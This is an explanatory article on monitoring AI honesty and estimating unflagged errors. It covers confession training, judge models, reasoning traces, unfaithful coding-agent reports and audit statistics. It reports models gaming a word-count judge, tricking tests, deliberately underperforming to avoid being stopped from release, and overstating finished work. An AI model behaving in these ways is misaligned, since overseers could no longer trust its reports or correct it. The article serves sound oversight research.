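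The method depends on rewarding the report separately from the answer. If admitting a fault lowered the reward for the answer, the model would learn to deny its faults, but if it raised that reward, the model could gain by committing faults to admit. With separate rewards, a model that cheated on a task keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets another for admitting it.

The judge model that scores confessions can also be fooled. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming task to explain why honesty might still earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more on average. If it then denies cheating in its confession, the denial might also fool the judge half the time. But an admission is easy to write and confirm, because the model can point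 to the line of code that cheats. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, honesty earns more reward for the confession.

OpenAI tested confessions, in which a model reports its own failures, using a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge caught fewer of these failures as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

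Word counts suit the method well, because the judge can confirm an admission by counting the words in one sentence. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, objects that a report with nothing to admit is as hard to verify as the answer itself. For example, the storage chatbot's confession might state that its advice was accurate, and the judge would need to know what the setting does to confirm that.

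### How often confessions are wrong

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess averaged 4.4%. This is a share of all cases, including those with nothing to confess, so it isn't the share of violations that went unconfessed. A model that broke instructions 4.4% of the time and never confessed would get the same figure.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary of the research, reports that in 11 of 12 tests, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. The table shows the results for five tests of hallucination (the published shares add up to 95.3%).

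| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures imply a miss rate of about 7% and a false-alarm rate of about 21%. If a support chatbot with those rates gave 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, its confessions would flag about 47 of the wrong answers and 196 of the right ones, so four in five confessions would be false. The rates could be quite different on ordinary questions, so an operator would need to measure them before showing confessions to customers.

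Models differ in how often they confess to traits they weren't trained to have. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four such traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5–20% of 40 questions about each. Two Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been accurate, since a model can invent citations without being trained to.

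It is also unclear how much the confession training adds. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run and found little change when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often stated that it had failed an instruction, while the untrained model tended to be unsure. Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model deliberately gave wrong answers because a high score would have stopped its release. It often admitted the wrong answers without giving the reason.

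*Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps the report apart from the answer by putting the reporting behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches off while the model answers. Training the adapter therefore can't make the answers worse, whereas confession training changes the weights that the model also uses to answer. The adapter can still use only what the model knows.

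### Mistakes the model doesn't know about

According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake. A confession can reveal that the model took a shortcut, ignored an instruction or guessed. It helps little with an honest mistake, because the model has to find the error before it can report it.

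The model admitted most of its false statements in the hallucination tests, possibly because many hallucinations are guesses and a model can have some indication that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues' argument about test scores fits this explanation, since a model that has learned to guess when unsure can admit that it guessed when a separate reward favours honesty. But the storage chatbot isn't guessing when it relies on an outdated wiki page, so its confession would probably list "Tell the user whether the change is safe", mark it as done and cite the page.

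Sincere mistakes appear to be common in longer work. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests coding agents on features that change over several stages. After a stage that failed hidden tests, the agents did not notice the earlier errors 94.9% of the time. Even when an agent's own tests passed in the stage after a failure, its code passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. An agent reporting honestly in this situation would say that all its tests had passed.

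### Asking for a report without training

An operator who can't train a model can still ask it for a report. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 synthetic logs of an assistant at work. In each log, the assistant ran a query and then a broader one, which the tool accepted but never returned results for. The user then asked a question that needed the broader results. A faithful reply would be that the answer wasn't available yet.

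Rocchia compared the plain log with two additions to it. One was the sentence "Be honest in your response." The other was a form for the model to fill in after its reply, with a section for anything unresolved.

| Added to the log | Ignored the missing data | Mentioned it but answered with old data | Said it could not answer yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest" | 9 | 83 | 8 |
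| Form | 70 | 26 | 4 |

Another model sorted the replies, and its last category is unreliable: Rocchia agreed with its label on only 11 of the 15 replies checked there. The fall from 73 to 9 is too large for those disagreements to matter. One short sentence improved the reply far more than the long form did.

The form listed the missing data in 30 of the 100 logs and stated in the other 70 that nothing remained open. It never listed the gap when the reply had ignored it, so it gave the user no warning that wasn't already in the reply. But the model could find the gap when asked directly. In a preliminary check, Rocchia asked whether any tool call had left data missing, and the model answered yes for all 110 logs.

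The model filled in this form straight after the reply, without the separate request or the training that OpenAI used, so the result doesn't show that trained confessions would fail in the same way. But it supports a limit Barak and colleagues acknowledge: a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. Asking the storage chatbot "Did you check which version this server runs?" might reveal more than asking "Is anything unresolved?" Rocchia also wrote the software behind the form, and declares the conflict of interest.

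### Reading the reasoning

A reasoning trace can reveal an error that the model noticed but didn't report. In one of OpenAI's word-count examples, the model wrote in its trace that it should approximate and "may not be exact", then labelled its sentences as if the counts were right. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that must choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, identified 86 agents that sent a message judged false or misleading although they had acknowledged the problem in their reasoning.

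Reading a model's reasoning has an advantage over using confessions, because nobody has to know in advance what to ask. Barak and colleagues tested whether monitors could detect, for instance, that a hint had influenced an answer. In many of these tests, monitors that used confessions did worse than monitors that read the reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases. Confessions also work when a model writes no reasoning at all. That could become more important, as OpenAI said in September 2026 that reading the reasoning had become less dependable with GPT-6 Astra.

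### What system cards measure

Developers publish a system card, a document of test results, with most major models. Anthropic's cards and announcements in 2026 include several measures of how often its models fail to mention problems in their own work.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* says the model is about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. This ratio doesn't show how many flaws still go unmentioned, since the share could have fallen from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%.

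Another measure is how often a model's summaries of its code are dishonest. Digital Applied (2026) cites the June system card for rates of 4.6% with Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% with the older Sonnet 4.6. That is a very large improvement, but a test result doesn't establish how a model behaves in daily work. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, and the same card describes Mythos 5's failures in Anthropic's own use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that this material covers 886 sessions and six recurring kinds of failure, including skipping checks that take almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

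Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also hallucinated facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. This can happen if the newer model declines fewer questions. Suppose the older model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines 30. If the newer one answers 60 correctly and 22 incorrectly, and declines 18, it is more accurate but makes two more unflagged errors.

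Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, often with its own models as judges. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, warns that when evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, they may agree because they share assumptions.

### A second model checks real work reports

A reviewing model that sees only the answer has to rely on its own knowledge, while one that can open files or search can check the answer against evidence outside both models. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, tested the second kind of reviewer on reports from real programming sessions. Coding agents write these reports when they finish a task, and busy developers may read only the report.

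The researchers examined 435 reports, each from a different session, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported it "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version.

Users who challenged such a claim needed 4.3 further messages on average to deal with it. The agent's recorded working time averaged nearly 13 minutes, though it was under six minutes in half the cases.

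The reviewer, FaithDetector, runs on GPT-6 Astra and receives the report, the earlier conversation and the output of the agent's tools. Its instructions are to check what the agent observed, which work the evidence belongs to, how much the agent completed, and any technical explanation. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same records and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They checked both sets of results against human judgements of 2,356 claims.

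| | Plain question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 40.3% | 13.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | 78.8% | 90.9% |

The figures imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. The plain question missed roughly 195 of them and FaithDetector missed about 63. FaithDetector agreed with the human labels on about 96% of claims, but a reviewer that flagged nothing would have agreed on almost 80%, so the miss rate is a better measure of FaithDetector's value.

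Both reviewers used the same model and the same evidence, so the gap came from the instructions and how the reviewer worked through the claims. In one report, the agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning more items load as the user scrolls, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this, while the reviewer given the plain question found no clear problem.

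FaithDetector could also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, although a successful installation normally creates it.

The human labels are an imperfect standard because one researcher labelled each report and another verified the labels, which is less strict than two people labelling independently. The comparison also leaves out claims that the available records couldn't settle, which are probably the ones a reviewer would struggle with most in daily use.

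The reviewer compares a report only with the record of the work, so, like a faithfulness check, it would pass an accurate report from an agent that had followed an outdated wiki page.

### When both models are wrong

A reviewer with no outside source to check may make the same error as the model it reviews. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same error, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered incorrectly and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

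| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models should agree on a wrong answer. Question writers usually include a tempting wrong option, and two people who had never met would often both choose it. The reason for the agreement makes little difference for monitoring, because a reviewer that chooses the same wrong answer will not flag the error.

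A reviewer from another company is only slightly less likely to share a model's errors. After allowing for the other factors the researchers measured, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often. Some models from different companies made nearly the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

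Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges and treated each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared errors as correct. They underrated more accurate models, whose right answers they sometimes marked as wrong.

The 60% applies only to questions that both models get wrong, so it is not a miss rate. Suppose the storage chatbot and its reviewer each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, including 12 questions that both get wrong, and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 12, or about seven. If the reviewer answers each question itself and flags any difference, it will miss about seven of the chatbot's 20 errors, a miss rate of 36%. It will also flag eight of the chatbot's 80 right answers, because it gets those questions wrong.

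*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures both how often two models fail together and how often their wrong answers match, by dividing the number of cases in which both give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the storage example, that is about seven out of 28, or 26%. Across four pairs of models tested on difficult science questions, the figure ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%, so models in some pairs are far better suited to reviewing each other's answers than models in other pairs.

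Overlap also limits what an operator gains by adding a second reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, and the chatbot's answer gets a flag if either one objects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and 30% still get through. In general, when each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that gets past both is

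*m*² + *r* *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, both reviewers miss 19.5% of errors, so adding the second reviewer would bring only half the improvement it would if their misses were independent. The extra false alarms may not fall in proportion. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of right answers and these mistakes are independent, together they flag almost 10%.

An operator can measure how often two reviewers miss the same errors by giving both the same set of answers known to be wrong and counting how many each one misses and how many both miss. If they miss many of the same errors, giving the second reviewer different material to read may help more than switching to a model from another developer. Even a second copy of the same model could catch the bad advice about snapshots if it could read the current manual.

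## Estimating how many errors no one flagged

Every monitor described so far misses some errors, and an operator can't count them from the monitor's output. Estimating their number usually requires people to read answers that look fine.

Suppose a company runs an advice service that gives 100,000 answers a month, of which 3% are seriously wrong. Its monitor catches 70% of the seriously wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers.

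| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 2,100 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Other answers | 4,850 | 92,150 | 97,000 |
| Total | 6,950 | 93,050 | 100,000 |

Only 2,100 of the 6,950 flags are correct, or 30%. The 900 missed errors make up 0.97% of the unflagged answers. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give a general formula for that share:

*e*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*),

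where *e* is the share of all answers that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong answers that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of all answers that it flags. Here it gives 0.03 × 0.30/0.9305, or 0.97%. The company can count *f*, but in practice it knows neither *e* nor *c*.

### Why checking the flags isn't enough

If reviewers check all 6,950 flagged answers perfectly, they will find 2,100 errors, and they would find the same number if the unflagged answers contained 9,000 errors instead of 900. The monitor would then be catching only 19% of errors, but reviewers couldn't tell that from the flagged answers alone.

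The same limit applies to a medical trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Its expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to red alerts and rated 42 of them as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. That figure covers only outputs that came with alerts, so it can't measure how often the system should have raised an alert and didn't.

Watching the number of flags doesn't help either. Suppose an update doubles the error rate by adding 3,000 errors of a kind the monitor can't detect. The monitor still catches 2,100 errors, but there are now only 94,000 correct answers it could flag wrongly, so the total number of flags falls from 6,950 to 6,800. The company's dashboard shows this as a slight improvement.

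*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a measurement blind to a kind of failure if it gives the same values during the failure as in a healthy system and no other signal reveals the difference. The blindness is incidental if an available signal could reveal the failure but nobody has set up the check, and structural if no available signal could. For example, an outdated wiki page causes incidental blindness if the software could look up which version the server runs but doesn't.

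Bajaj also collected 36 publicly documented incidents and classified 19 (53%) as silent. No alert went off in these cases, and people discovered the failures through audits, manual reviews or user complaints. None of the four infrastructure failures were silent, compared with eight of the 13 failures of safety and legal compliance.

The 53% doesn't measure what share of a company's own errors go unflagged. Incidents become public because somebody noticed them, often after serious harm. The collection therefore leaves out failures that nobody has discovered, which lowers the figure, and failures that were caught early by an alarm, which raises it. It also includes five failures of evaluation systems, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. One source is the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon, an accounting system that dates from 1999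 and isn't AI in the usual sense.

### Reading a random sample

The most direct way to learn about the unflagged answers is to read some of them. Say the company draws 300 at random from the 93,050 and an expert checks each one. At an error rate of 0.97%, she should find about three errors. The chance that she finds none is

(1 − 0.0097)^300,

or about 5%.

If the audit finds no errors in a sample of 300, it can rule out only error rates above roughly 1%, because at a 1% rate a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. (In general, a sample of *n* with no errors leaves an upper limit of about 3/*n*.) One percent of 93,050 is about 930, so all 900 missed errors could still be present even if the audit found none.

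Finding three errors would also leave a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 190 and 2,700 errors among the unflagged answers. Since the monitor caught 2,100, its miss rate could be from 8% to 56%. A sample of 3,000 with 29 errors would narrow the estimate to between 600 and 1,300 unflagged errors.

At five minutes per answer, the small audit takes 25 hours and the large one 250. Checking every flag takes about 580 hours, so the company could free up time for a better audit by checking fewer flags. It could also read 300 answers a month and combine the results, as long as the service doesn't change much in the meantime.

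In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care (2025)*, a model reviewed the medication of 277 patients and raised no issue for 59 of them. A clinician found nothing to act on in any of the 59, but the sample is so small that the confidence interval still allows for a missed issue in up to about 6% of such patients. The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change, but in 85 cases it identified the issues only partly correctly, which a count of flags alone would not show.

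### An audit of a mental-health chatbot

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did a similar audit of Ash, a deployed mental-health chatbot. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs four of the six authors. A separate classifier checks for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and displays a banner with crisis resources. The chatbot can also give these resources itself.

The researchers took 20,000 random conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model judged each conversation four times, and psychologists reviewed the 344 that it flagged but the classifier did not. They confirmed signs of risk in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of these, so three users received nothing from either system during the conversation.

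The classifier detected 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. If all 456 were real cases, it missed 80 of 536, or 15%. Nobody reports how many were real, so its true miss rate among these conversations could be higher.

Because the judge could miss cases too, clinicians also reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing what either system had decided. They found signs of risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that users at risk went without resources in at most 0.5% of all conversations.

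That limit is not very reassuring, because only about 1% of the conversations contained signs of risk, and 0.5% of all conversations could be half of those. A result of six out of six is compatible with a miss rate as high as 46%. Random audits have this weakness whenever dangerous cases are rare, because reviewers spend most of their time on conversations with nothing to find.

### Correcting the monitor's count

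A company that wants a daily estimate can't have people read thousands of answers every day. It can instead correct the monitor's count if it knows how often the monitor is wrong. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for medical screening tests.

The flagged answers consist of the errors that the monitor catches and its false alarms. If *a* is the false-alarm rate, then

*f* = *ce* + *a*(1 − *e*),

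and solving for the share of wrong answers gives

*e* = (*f* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*).

For the invented service, the corrected error rate is (0.0695 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or 3%. The uncorrected flag rate, 6.95%, is more than twice the true rate.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the company assumes it is 6% instead of 5%, the estimate becomes (0.0695 − 0.06)/(0.70 − 0.06), or 1.5%, which is half the true error rate. At 7%, the estimate is below zero. An equally plausible mistake about the catch rate has much less effect. Assuming 60% instead of 70% gives 3.5%. To know the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, the company would need to run the monitor on roughly 1,800 answers that people had confirmed as right.

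Researchers have recently applied the correction to language models used as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation (2026)* derives the formula and its statistical behaviour. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)*, GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 human-labelled pairs, it caught 87.1% of the similar ones and had a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The researchers then corrected its counts on 65,704 pairs, setting any negative estimate to zero.

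Negative estimates usually mean that the judge's error rates come from too few examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating? (2026)* estimated one of its judge's two error rates on a film catalogue from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation (2026)* points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the monitor barely separates right answers from wrong ones. If a monitor catches 10% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of other answers, a mistake of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate by about 10 percentage points. The paper also considers starting from the error rate people find in a random sample and using the monitor only to adjust it. If the monitor flags 7.5% of the sample but 6.95% of all answers, the sample probably has a slightly higher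 error rate than the full set, so the method lowers the estimate slightly.

No correction can help when the monitor flags nothing. With *f* at zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true error rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report such a case in *Catching One in Five*. The automatic quality gate of a deployed food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

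In this case the fault was mostly in how the company had connected the parts. A judging model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Connecting the notes to the gate would have given the company something to correct, but the company would still have had to measure how often the notes were wrong.

### Comparing two reviewers

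People miss errors too, and capture–recapture estimates how many they missed from the overlap between the errors two reviewers found. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to 1896, when Petersen devised it to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord.

Suppose two reviewers read the same batch of answers without consulting each other. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 30 of the second's 50, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors, the total is 60/0.60, or 100. Together the two found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80, which leaves about 20 that neither saw.

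Zhang and colleagues report that two people independently labelled 80 conversations with the ordering agent. One marked 15 as defective, the other marked 9, and 8 conversations were on both lists. The estimated total is 15 × 9/8, or about 17 defective conversations, of which the two people had found 16 between them.

The reviewers have to record which errors they found as well as how many. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages (2025)* reports that physicians found errors in 57 of 100 draft messages to patients, while two automatic checkers flagged 43 and 36. The first checker therefore missed at least 14 of the 57. If some of its 43 flags were on messages the physicians considered error-free, it missed more, but the totals don't show how many.

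The method assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the batch also contains 60 errors that match an outdated wiki page both reviewers rely on. Neither reviewer flags them, so the estimate stays at 100 although the true total is 160.

This is a serious problem when both reviewers are language models, because models often make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* gave three other models the 84 cases that one judging model had confidently gotten wrong. The three models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Pairing a model with a person should reduce the overlap, but the estimate is still best read as a minimum.

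### Planting known errors

A company can also measure the monitor's catch rate by planting answers it knows are wrong. If it plants 200 and the monitor flags 140, the catch rate is 70%, give or take about six points. Reviewers have confirmed 2,100 real errors among the flags, so the estimated total is 2,100/0.70, or 3,000. Planted errors also show whether a check works at all, as Wu's sabotage tests did.

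The estimate is right only if planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If the monitor catches 90% of the planted errors and 70% of the real ones, the company will calculate a total of 2,333 real errors and think the monitor missed 233, when it missed 900.

The estimate also depends on the mix of errors. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults of eight kinds in correct records of AI agents working with simulated patient files. Six open models caught 84% of them on average, but only 49% of those where the agent misreported a value from the file. If misreported values made up half of the errors in real use, the average would drop to about 69%. In nine of 40 checked cases that the models had called safe, their own explanations acknowledged that the value contradicted the file.

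Obvious errors are easy to plant and catch. In *When Auditors Fabricate (2026)*, a model found nine of 12 absurd phrases that the researchers had inserted into documents, but only six of 12 plausible statements whose meaning they had reversed. *The Semantic Illusion (2025)* reports that errors made by swapping answers between questions were trivial to detect, but the same kind of detector failed on real errors, which kept the subject and style of a right answer.

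A compromise is to set up conditions that lead the model to make its own mistakes. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish these mistakes from both natural and artificial errors. The company could put an outdated page in a test copy of its wiki and let the service write wrong answers from it. These answers would be as fluent as the service's real errors, but they would all have the same cause.

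### Sampling where errors do most harm

A simple random sample gives every answer the same chance of selection, regardless of its importance. If 3,050 of the unflagged answers tell someone to delete data or change permissions, and the other 90,000 are routine, a random sample of 300 would include only about ten of the dangerous ones.

The company could instead read 150 from each group and weight the results. Each dangerous answer in the sample stands for 3,050/150, or about 20 answers, and each routine one stands for 600. If reviewers find six errors in the dangerous group and one in the routine group, the estimate is

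6 × 20.3 + 1 × 600 ≈ 722.

Without the weights, seven errors in 300 answers would suggest about 2,170.

The company now has a much better estimate of dangerous errors, about 122, and a worse one of the total, which changes by 600 with every routine error found. To estimate total harm as precisely as possible, the number of answers read from each group should be proportional to

*N* × *h* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

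where *N* is the size of the group, *h* is the harm an error in it does, and *p* is a rough guess at its error rate. If a dangerous error does 100 times as much harm as a routine one, and the guesses are 4% and 0.9%, about 260 of the 300 readings should go to the dangerous group. If it does ten times as much harm, about 125 should. Some should always go to the routine group, because the software that sorts the answers will put a few dangerous ones there.

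Harm also depends on whether people follow the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, evaluators judged 115 responses, or 7.8%, potentially harmful. Clinicians appeared to have adopted this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in another 42. An operator that can see which advice people acted on could read more of those answers.

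If a language model labels the sample instead of a person, its mistakes may be concentrated among the risky answers. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling (2026)*, the Rogan–Gladen correction then gives a wrong result, because error rates measured on routine examples don't apply. The company would need to measure the model's error rates separately for risky and routine answers.

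Bajaj's failure budgets also weight failures by harm. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The weighted total per 1,000 requests can be at most 1 for decisions such as medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments.

Bajaj's example contains a mistake. A credit service with one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests has a weighted total of 5, or 0.05 per 1,000. That is 5% of its budget, but the table lists 50% and a warning.

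A larger problem is that the budget counts only observed failures. If the 900 missed errors in the invented service are high-severity, they come to 18 per 1,000 requests, more than three times the limit for customer service. A company that knew of only 20 of them from complaints would calculate 0.4 per 1,000 and believe it had used 8% of its budget. The company should use the audit's estimate in the formula instead.
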